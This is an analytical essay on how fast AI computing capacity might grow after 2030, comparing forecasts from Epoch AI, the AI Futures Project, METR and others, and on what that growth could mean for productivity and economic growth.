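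The history of computing is a more serious problem for the argument. Technology advanced far more slowly than the computing capacity that Hilbert and López measured, because computers could do only part of the work of research. AI research effort could likewise grow 25-fold a year and still produce only modest results until AI can do nearly all of that work. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept this, since they apply the 25-fold figure mainly to the period after AI has matched human researchers.

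### When human text runs out

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and the supply of such text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text and that developers would have used all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. The person who shared *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* on an online forum expected the shortage between 2028 and 2031.

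A rough calculation supports the early part of that range. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per adjustable parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 1,300 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, with all the growth going into pretraining, they would have reached that size around 2027.

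Developers can postpone the shortage of text by training on the same text several times. But they also train many models on far more text than the rule implies, because a small model trained this way is cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability.

Better use of existing text has so far been one of the main sources of "algorithmic" progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the product of the separate gains. Most of the newer collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering one archive repeatedly must eventually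 stop helping. Patel and Han warn that filtering may also matter less for large models, which can learn from poor text without losing much.

Developers already use reinforcement learning to partly get around the shortage of training text. A model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Because the model produces its own training material, the developer needs tasks and computing power more than text. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and larger amounts of reinforcement learning.

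On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Ho and colleagues attribute this acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, but it began some months before the first of these models appeared.

Synthetic data, training material written by AI, also helps. But when a small model learns from a larger one's answers, efficiency estimates usually include only the small model's training. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the original's training compute. That saving was possible only because the original had already been trained.

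Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that good data will become harder to obtain once AI passes human experts. Companies can now pay bankers or programmers to demonstrate their work. AI systems that are better than the best humans will have nobody to copy, so they will have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by inventing problems whose answers are easy to check. Both methods take a lot of computing power.

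A shortage of human text reduces the value of ever-larger pretraining runs, but it probably increases the demand for chips elsewhere. Running models for customers uses up no training text. The greater danger for AI developers is that reinforcement learning may work poorly outside fields with checkable answers. Forethought finds that reinforcement learning on one kind of task still has only limited benefits for other kinds. If developers had to build separate training tasks for every part of every job, their progress would depend on how quickly they could build them, and extra gigawatts would be worth less.

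### Whether algorithms would keep improving without more hardware

The estimate of 4.5-fold growth in effective compute assumes that algorithms keep improving at their past rate while hardware growth slows sharply. There is good reason to doubt this, because evidence shows that many gains appear only at large scale. Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse tie algorithmic progress even more closely to training compute in their moderate scenario, where algorithms become about 5.4 times as efficient for every tenfold increase in compute.

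The next table applies these assumptions to the two growth rates for gigawatts. It assumes that operations per watt still rise by 40 per cent a year and that training runs grow in line with total computing capacity. In the middle row, half of the usual progress continues even if training compute grows more slowly, and the other half slows in proportion to that growth rate. The last row uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's ratio.

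| Share of algorithmic progress that depends on larger training runs | Algorithms, 6.8% growth | Effective compute, 6.8% growth | Algorithms, 25% growth | Effective compute, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Half | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold |
| All | 1.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

If all algorithmic progress depends on larger runs, effective compute doubles each year on the slow path. The fast path's advantage after ten years then rises from 4.8-fold to about 15-fold, and the slow path needs almost four more years to reach the level the fast path reached in ten. Because hardware also determines how quickly algorithms improve in this case, it matters much more than the simple multiplication suggests.

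Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that looks useless at small scale may also prove valuable at large scale, but nobody will notice unless they have the computing power to test it at that scale.

It is unclear how easily more researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), cited by Tadepalli, reach opposite answers depending on what counts as research computing. Companies can readily replace computing with researchers if all of it counts, but extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing if only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter. Even in a hardware slowdown, with gigawatts growing by 6.8 per cent a year, computing capacity would still rise by about half each year. Developers could then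 run as many of these large experiments as before, as long as the largest models grew no faster than computing capacity.

AI systems that do AI research could offset some of the loss. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it, while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. The loop can sustain itself only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks fast enough and each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI at least twice as efficient. He estimates from past data that each doubling makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above that threshold. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he cautions that this is not the probability that such a loop will occur.

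The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. In an appendix, Tadepalli gives a growth rate for research inputs that includes it. With that rate, doubling research effort makes AI only about 1.7 times as efficient. If half of past progress depended on larger training runs, as Forethought suggests it might, his original estimate would fall to about 1.5. In either case, the loop would not sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers would still speed up progress, but each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one.

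They could in principle make up for this with numbers. If doubling research effort made AI 1.5 times as efficient, effort would have to grow about 6.5-fold a year for efficiency to keep tripling annually. The leading companies have increased their staff about 2.4-fold a year, so only AI could supply that much labour. But in a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers may be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

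So far there is some evidence that AI speeds up programming, but much less that it speeds up discovery. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Coding is only one part of AI research, and probably the part that a shortage of chips affects least. If AI speeds up coding while a lack of hardware delays experiments, it will offset only some of the slowdown.

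## What forecasts and scenarios assume about capacity after 2030

Most published outlooks on AI stop at 2030, when the Wachters' decade of growth would begin. The few that go further project growth in the 2030s of between about 5 per cent and more than threefold a year. About half of that spread arises because the forecasters measure different things.

### Outlooks that stop at 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* measured how fast AI's main inputs had been growing, looked for anything likely to stop that growth, and otherwise extended the trends. Orders and construction plans supported those trends only up to about 2028.

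Some of the trends also could not continue together for much longer. Epoch AI expected the computing power used in the largest training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year, but the total computing power of installed AI chips to grow only 2.3-fold. In 2025 a leading run used about 2.5 per cent of the installed chips. If runs get no longer, as Epoch AI thinks likely, fourfold growth would raise that share to about 40 per cent by 2030, and fivefold growth would require more chips than the world would have.

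Chip design is a less pressing limit. Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which AI hardware could still improve at least 50-fold. At 40 per cent a year, a 50-fold improvement would take until about 2037.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that exponential growth in computing power is technically feasible until around 2030. They write that computing power for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data, and would grow about 3,000-fold if the fivefold yearly trend continued. A 125-fold increase over five years is only about 2.6-fold a year. They also judge that training runs could keep growing at current rates without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy, so the 125-fold figure is not a ceiling.

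The experts consulted disagree about what will happen after 2030. Some expect data, chips, capital and energy to become too hard to obtain at the necessary scale, while others expect researchers to find ways around the shortages. The report includes four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These also end in 2030, and they range from a halt in AI progress to rapid acceleration. The historical parallel for a halt is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

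The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has a more practical reason for its end date. Civil servants use the scenarios to test policies, and forecasts about particular AI models would soon be out of date. The office replaced its previous set, published in April 2025, after fourteen months. In two of the five new scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because computing power runs short. The cause is general supply constraints in one and a geopolitical conflict that disrupts supply chains in the other. Each scenario has a short "Outlook to 2040" that discusses jobs, economic growth and security but gives no growth rate for AI capacity. The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

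Industry forecasts also tend to end in 2030. EnergyNow (2026) reports that energy analysts at EIR expect yearly production of AI chips to rise from about 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Yearly output would then grow by 54 per cent a year, which is not the same as the growth rate of installed capacity. If output stayed at 25 gigawatts a year after 2030 and a quarter of the installed stock retired each year, capacity would level off at 100 gigawatts. If EIR's figures cover only the chips, multiplying by Epoch AI's ratio of 2.5 to include the rest of each site gives about 250 gigawatts.

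### Trends extended into the 2030s

In *AI in 2040*, a discussion recorded in 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI extrapolated the trends further. Edelman expected growth in training compute to slow from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold or threefold, mainly because developers would stop lengthening their training runs. Very long runs delay a product's release.

The two forecasters nevertheless expected the largest run of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest runs of 2025. For that to happen, computing power per run would have to quadruple each year. If it tripled each year, the increase would be only 243-fold. Developers could make up some of the difference by using whole data centres for training instead of parts of them, but they could make that switch only once.

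Sevilla then suggested that training runs might grow another 100-fold by 2034, or about 3.2-fold a year. It is hard to see where the chips would come from. If the 2030 run already used 40 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips and the 2034 run used all of it, capacity in gigawatts would still have to grow by almost 80 per cent a year between those years, assuming chips became 40 per cent more efficient each year. Epoch AI's trend for energy demand leads to about 315 gigawatts in 2030, and growth at that rate would take capacity past three terawatts in 2034.

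Edelman also proposed two rules of thumb. The first is Epoch AI's lead-time estimate that each tenfold expansion takes a year longer than the one before. Under this rule, growth slows only gradually. A tenfold expansion over four years is growth of 78 per cent a year, and over five years it is 58 per cent. Growth would fall to about 25 per cent a year only when a tenfold expansion took ten years.

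Her second rule is that investors will put in roughly ten times AI's current yearly revenue. Under that rule, the first year of growth from 380 gigawatts to four terawatts would require $245 billion of revenue at the Wachters' price, or $780 billion at $40 billion per gigawatt. Investment has been a smaller multiple of revenue so far. If all AI revenue is about twice that of Anthropic and OpenAI combined, the five largest builders are spending roughly three times AI revenue in 2026.

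Sevilla and Edelman expected growth to speed up again late in the 2030s, when large numbers of robots could build data centres and power plants. When AI's power use in 2040 came up, they only joked about petawatts and yottawatts. One petawatt is about 50 times the world's present energy use. They stressed that this scenario was their single most likely one, not a middle estimate. Sevilla's middle estimate was later, perhaps by a decade.

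The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The model estimates how much effective compute AI would need to automate the work of AI companies, and when a leading company would have that much. It assumes that growth in the inputs slows, because chip production, investment, recruitment and energy all have limits. Its lower projections for the leading company's computing power and staff pushed back the forecast date for fully automated coding by about a year compared with the model behind *AI 2027*.

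The model's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond, but the forecasters warn that the simulations become more likely to diverge from reality the further ahead they go. The forecasters suggest as a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The available figures for the doubling of AI capacity in gigawatts go back to 2020, so at the end of 2025 the rule would have the doubling continue until about 2030. The growth of training compute dates from 2010 and would continue until about 2040. The rule is crude, but it is another reason to end a forecast of gigawatts at 2030.

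In most of the group's simulations, however, the majority of progress comes from software. The group's forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his middle estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new ways to estimate the effective compute needed, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and the dates moved slightly earlier.

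By November, Kokotajlo expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the group had gone a little too far and put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. General forecasters have been much more sceptical of sudden acceleration. In an earlier pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, skilled generalist forecasters gave an 8 per cent chance that six years of AI progress would soon take only two, while AI forecasting specialists gave 20 per cent.

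Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI, reports that in April 2025 the AI Futures Project expected world capacity to reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. An earlier version of the Europe 2031 page gives the project's updated figure as 300 gigawatts. The *Compute Forecast* uses an S-shaped curve to extend this by one year, to 373 gigawatts in 2031, which is growth of 24 per cent. It shows growth slowing steadily from a historical 3.4-fold a year to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031, and attributes the slowdown mainly to the supply of EUV machines. Its figure assumes that about half of the machines' capacity goes to AI.

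This outlook bears more directly on the 25 per cent threshold than any other published one. Its capacity in 2031 is close to the 380 gigawatts of the Wachters' transformative scenario and is growing at almost exactly the threshold rate. But the growth rate is falling, and capacity after 2031 depends on how quickly it continues to fall. If capacity kept growing by 24 per cent a year, it would reach about 2,650 gigawatts in 2040. An S-curve drawn through 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 300 in 2030 and 373 in 2031 levels off at only about 520. The outlook uses its curve for only one extra year, so it would be unfair to treat 520 gigawatts as its forecast. Still, the calculation shows that a growth rate of 25 per cent in 2031 is a poor guide to growth over the following nine years.

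### How much a slowdown in computing would delay AI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect what AI can do. Its measure is the time horizon used by METR, a research group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's software tasks, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

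The calculation has two parts. Time horizons depend on the effective compute used in training. Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments that need computing power of their own, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. With growth counted in doublings, and with the paper's estimates filled in, the two relationships are

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

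growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth in experimental compute

If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's computing power, each doubling of that power lengthens its models' time horizon by 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89 of a doubling. This is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its research computing and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Halving the growth of computing power would therefore halve the growth of time horizons.

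Whitfill and his colleagues took OpenAI's projection of its computing budget up to 2030 and assumed that the 2029–30 growth rate would continue afterwards. They converted dollars into operations by assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate as from 2018 to 2025. In their forecast, OpenAI's computing power grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and much more slowly after that.

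On this path, AI succeeds at month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

Progress that takes about a year on the old trend takes about five on the slower one, so the dates imply that OpenAI's computing power grows by only very roughly 25 to 40 per cent a year. Better chips could provide nearly all of that growth, in which case its capacity in gigawatts would hardly increase. A decade of 25 per cent annual growth in gigawatts would be far faster than the growth implied by this study's slowdown.

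Whitfill and colleagues tested the first relationship on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each built with the same algorithms at different sizes. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within the groups they compared, or 95 per cent after a correction for how the developers had balanced model size and training data. The benefit of extra computing power appeared to shrink as models grew. Allowing for this lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are little evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

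The main model's largest assumption is that computing power, not labour, limits research on algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If growth in computing power halved but staff numbers kept growing at their recent rate, growth in time horizons would slow by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent. But the main model rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

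### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have grown much faster than the study's trend. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The Government Office for Science gives METR's figure for February 2026 as 12 hours. METR changed the tasks in between, so comparing the two figures does not give a growth rate.

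This casts doubt on the fixed link between computing power and time horizons. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold a year. If the link had held, leading developers' computing power would also have had to grow about tenfold a year, but OpenAI's grew only about fourfold a year between 2023 and 2025. This does not refute the forecast of a slowdown, which was not due to start until about 2028.

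One explanation is that developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning from 2024. Kokotajlo pointed out in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that they cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it uses most of their training compute. Growth would then fall back towards the old trend.

The other explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which would undermine the study's central assumption. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report because it considered the information commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the acceleration is likely to last.

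The next table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when models would reach longer tasks at four rates of growth. The last two rows apply the study's link between computing power and time horizons, with operations per watt rising by 40 per cent a year, and assume that the slower growth begins immediately.

| Time horizon doubles every | Basis | Month-long tasks (167 hours) | Year-long tasks (2,000 hours) |
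|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest trend | Late summer 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | Trend of 2019–2025 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 15 months | Gigawatts grow 25% a year | Early 2030 | 2034 |
| 21 months | Gigawatts grow 6.8% a year | Mid-2031 | 2037 |

The study's date of 2033 for month-long tasks now looks too late. Even if task length went back to doubling every seven months, AI would reach year-long tasks before the end of 2030, so slower growth in capacity after that date would not delay them. Slower growth could still delay reliable AI, since these figures are for tasks that a model completes only half the time. It could also limit how many copies of a capable model companies can run.

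### The assumptions side by side

The table lists each outlook's growth rate for the years after 2030, first in the outlook's own measure and then in gigawatts. An asterisk marks a rate inferred from an outlook's other figures. The conversions assume that operations per watt rise by 40 per cent a year and that the cost per gigawatt stays constant. The row for SpaceX uses the Wachters' reading of Musk's figure of a terawatt a year, starting from 380 gigawatts.

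| Outlook | Measure | Yearly growth to 2030 | Yearly growth after 2030 | After 2030, in gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* (Epoch AI) | Computing capacity of all AI chips | 2.3-fold | Not given | – |
| Bengio and colleagues | Largest training run | 2.6-fold* to 5-fold | Not given | – |
| Government Office for Science | None | Not given | Not given | – |
| EIR, in EnergyNow | Gigawatts of AI chips made each year | 54%* (from 2023) | Not given | – |
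| *AI in 2040* (Epoch AI) | Largest training run | 2.5-fold to 4-fold* | 3.2-fold* until 2034 | Almost 80%* |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, moderate scenario | Computing power for inference | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold until 2035 | 79%* |
| SpaceX's long-term goal | Gigawatts | Not given | 26.5%* | 26.5%* |
| Europe 2031 | Gigawatts | 58%* | 24%* in 2031 | 24%* in 2031 |
| Wachter and Wachter | Dollars of AI equipment | Varies by scenario | 6.8% | 6.8%* |
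| International Energy Agency, Base Case | Electricity used by all data centres | 15% | 5% | 5%* |
| Nesov, if funding stops rising | Largest training system | 3.55-fold until 2028 | 1.4-fold | 0%* |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One developer's research computing | Slows from 2028 | 1.25- to 1.4-fold* | About 0%* |

Annual growth rates after 2030 range from 5 per cent to a 3.2-fold increase when each forecast or scenario is taken on its own measure. Converted to gigawatts, they range from zero to about 80 per cent, and the spread is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale.

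Growth rates in *AI in 2030* depend on what is measured, even though they belong to a single forecast. Energy demand grows 1.6-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, which together roughly produce the forecast 2.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity. The largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year because they also use a growing share of the world's chips. Growth in power therefore accounts for less than a third of the growth in training runs, again on a logarithmic scale.

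Forecasts for a single developer also overstate world growth, because a company can gain market share. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, so they still had room to gain share.

The remaining disagreement is about how fast capacity will grow. Sevilla and Edelman expect the existing trend to continue, with growth slowing as projects get bigger but staying well above 25 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a recent growth rate will continue for ten years. Neither forecast checks whether factories could supply the chips. Europe 2031 does, and has growth slowing to about 25 per cent a year by 2031.

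For others, fast growth is a goal. Musk's terawatt a year is a target for a company that has to raise money. Europe 2031 includes an alternative ending in which Europe aims for 15 per cent of the world's AI capacity by 2031 instead of about 5 per cent. European capacity would have to grow by about 95 per cent a year from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, compared with 60 per cent in the main scenario. The world total would be the same in both versions, because chipmakers are already producing nearly as much as they can. Rapid growth in one region is therefore poor evidence that the whole world could grow as fast.

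Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, growth in capacity after 2030 would depend on what countries agreed to allow. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes the plan as a strategy scenario, not a forecast. Kommersant reports that, under the plan, countries would temporarily stop training the most powerful models and would set up data centres and chip factories so that they could be quickly disabled if anyone broke the agreement.

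Wachter and Wachter treat a decade of 25 per cent annual growth after 2030 as an extreme case, with a probability of about 0.6 per cent in their model. In the International Energy Agency's fastest scenario, data centres' electricity use grows by 14 per cent a year up to 2035, although that figure includes ordinary computing, which lowers it. The Wachters rely on share prices and the agency starts from current industry projections, so the caution in both estimates has little to do with how fast factories can expand.

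## How capacity growth becomes a productivity boom, and when

People who agree on how fast AI capacity will grow can still disagree about what it will do to the economy. A data centre adds to output only if customers use it for something they value, and the effect on total output depends on how much of the economy AI already accounts for. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen published estimates, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year.

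### From the AI sector to the whole economy

A sector's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate. In the Wachters' moderate scenario, AI produces 8 per cent of output. If that sector grew by 25 per cent a year, it would add 2 percentage points to GDP growth (0.08 × 25). In their singularity scenario, AI produces 39 per cent of output, and the same growth rate would add nearly 10 points.

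AI's contribution to GDP growth rises over time because a fast-growing sector becomes a larger part of the economy. Suppose AI starts at 8 per cent of output and grows by 25 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 2 per cent. After ten years, AI makes up 40 per cent of output, and GDP growth has risen from 3.8 per cent a year to about 10. The economy is 87 per cent larger, compared with 22 per cent if everything had grown by 2 per cent a year.

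This calculation is generous because it assumes AI output grows as fast as AI capacity. Under the Wachters' production function, 25 per cent more equipment with no change in productivity raises AI output by only 7.7 per cent. The smaller sector would then add 0.6 points to GDP growth and the larger one 3 points. For output to grow by 25 per cent, productivity must also rise by 25 per cent. Algorithms have improved much faster than that, but productivity here means the value of what AI produces, which does not triple when a model answers the same questions with a third of the computing power.

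Construction also counts towards GDP, whether or not anyone uses the finished data centre. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 per cent growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025. Such spending adds to growth only while it keeps rising, and it can do so without raising productivity.

The example also adds AI output to other output as though each unit would always be worth the same. Wachter and Wachter do this too. They acknowledge that AI may stall if it depends on other kinds of work, and they treat this possibility as part of their uncertainty about further booms. But their model leaves out that a shortage of other work would become more serious with every boom.

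### When other work stays scarce

Even if AI reviews contracts in seconds, a company can't sign more deals unless its managers have time to negotiate them. Economists call such tasks complements. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for a lack of another. If it is 1 or higher, enough AI can compensate for any shortage of other work, but if it is below 1, even unlimited AI can raise output only up to a limit.

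With two kinds of task and an elasticity of 0.5, the size of the economy compared with its starting level is

1 / (s/a + (1 − s)/h)

Here s is the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks at the start, a is the number of times their output has multiplied, and h is the same multiple for all other work. Ten years of growth at 25 per cent makes a equal to 9.3. If other work does not grow at all, h is 1, and an AI sector that starts with 39 per cent of spending gives

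1 / (0.39/9.3 + 0.61) ≈ 1.53

Output rises by 53 per cent in ten years. If total output were just the sum of the two sectors' outputs, it would more than quadruple. The table shows the same decade under other assumptions, again with no growth in other work.

| How AI combines with other work | AI starts at 8% of output | AI starts at 39% of output |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs add up | 1.67 times (5.2% a year) | 4.24 times (15.5% a year) |
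| Elasticity of 0.5 | 1.08 times (0.7% a year) | 1.53 times (4.4% a year) |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | 1.04 times (0.4% a year) | 1.23 times (2.1% a year) |
| Elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI output | 1.09 times | 1.64 times |

AI's contribution to growth fades because its output becomes cheap. If AI starts with a 39 per cent share of spending and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, it raises GDP by 8.5 per cent in the first year but by only 1.6 per cent in the tenth. By then AI accounts for about 6 per cent of spending, and most spending goes on work that AI can't do.

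Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the scarce tasks "weak links". They consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. For software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, this would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, they put the gain at 18 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. The gain would be 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and output would more than triple at 0.75.

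Those examples hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain). AI capacity therefore raises productivity far more if it lets AI take over new tasks than if AI only does more of the same ones.

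Physical work limits the productivity gains from AI, since a building designed by AI still needs someone to put it up. Slow adoption also limits them, because companies have to change how they operate before AI can do their work. IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026) reports Levie's view that teams could produce up to ten times as much if they redesign their work around AI. In Cunningham's summary of a Goldman Sachs forecast, earlier productivity booms began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses had adopted the technology. With the same delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022, an AI boom would begin in about 2042.

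### The case for explosive growth

The argument for much faster growth starts from the possibility that no important task remains a bottleneck. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what standard growth models imply if machines can do all the work of production, including building more machines. Labour would then no longer limit output, and the economy could expand by accumulating machines.

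In one calculation, the economy's long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can make more of. Today the main such input is labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year would produce growth of 1.5 per cent. If machines replaced labour and only natural resources remained scarce, with a 5 per cent share of income, the same progress would produce growth of 20 per cent. Automating production is enough for this result. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

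Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI workers could multiply quickly and that automating many tasks over a short period would itself produce a burst of growth. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth.

*GATE* (2025), by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, turns the argument into a simulation. Investment in chips and research increases the world's effective compute, which lets AI perform a larger share of labour tasks and lets companies run more "digital workers" on each. Output rises, and the economy invests part of the increase in more computing power, which starts the cycle again. With the default settings, world output is growing by about 30 per cent a year in 2035, according to Cunningham.

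In the model, growth can take off before AI has automated every task. Potlogea and Ho report that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, and that explosive growth requires automating 50 to 70 per cent. They also ran a version in which investors are uncertain, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

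GATE includes weak links, but they are milder than those of Jones and Tonetti. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 between labour tasks, compared with their 0.3. The next table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for elasticities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, in a simplified economy where AI does a given share of all work with unlimited productivity.

| Share of work that AI does | Elasticity 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity about 0.6 (GATE) |
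|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 35 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | about 1,200 |

If AI took over half of all work within ten years, output would grow by 3 per cent a year at the lowest elasticity and by about 11 per cent at the highest. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to determine which growth rate is closer. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and most are for broad groups of occupations rather than the individual tasks that AI takes over.

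GATE's dates are less convincing than its mechanism. They assume investment of about a quarter of world output from 2025, so the world is already far behind the default path. Erdil does not accept the path as a forecast either. In remarks that Cunningham quotes, he says he does not predict average growth of 30 per cent in the United States over ten years, and that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer". (Average growth of 30 per cent would make the economy almost 14 times as large in a decade. A single year of such growth in 2035 would be a much weaker claim.)

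Automated research could produce an earlier boom. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research, with 5 per cent automation elsewhere, leads to a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here means growth that accelerates without limit, unlike in the Wachters' scenario of the same name.

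The six years start when AI developers fully automate software research, which has not happened yet. If they did so at the end of 2028, the simulation would reach its singularity by 2034, and each year's delay in automation would delay the singularity by a year. Bottlenecks do not prevent this result if automation spreads quickly enough, but much of the disagreement among economists is about whether it can spread that quickly through laboratories and factories.

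### The case for a slower boom

Jones and Tonetti extend their historical analysis into the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and automation speeds up the search for ideas. In one of the two versions they run, machines everywhere continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the historical gap for American business. Growth rises only to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration.

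In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. This version starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the usual American rate, so it assumes that growth has already sped up.

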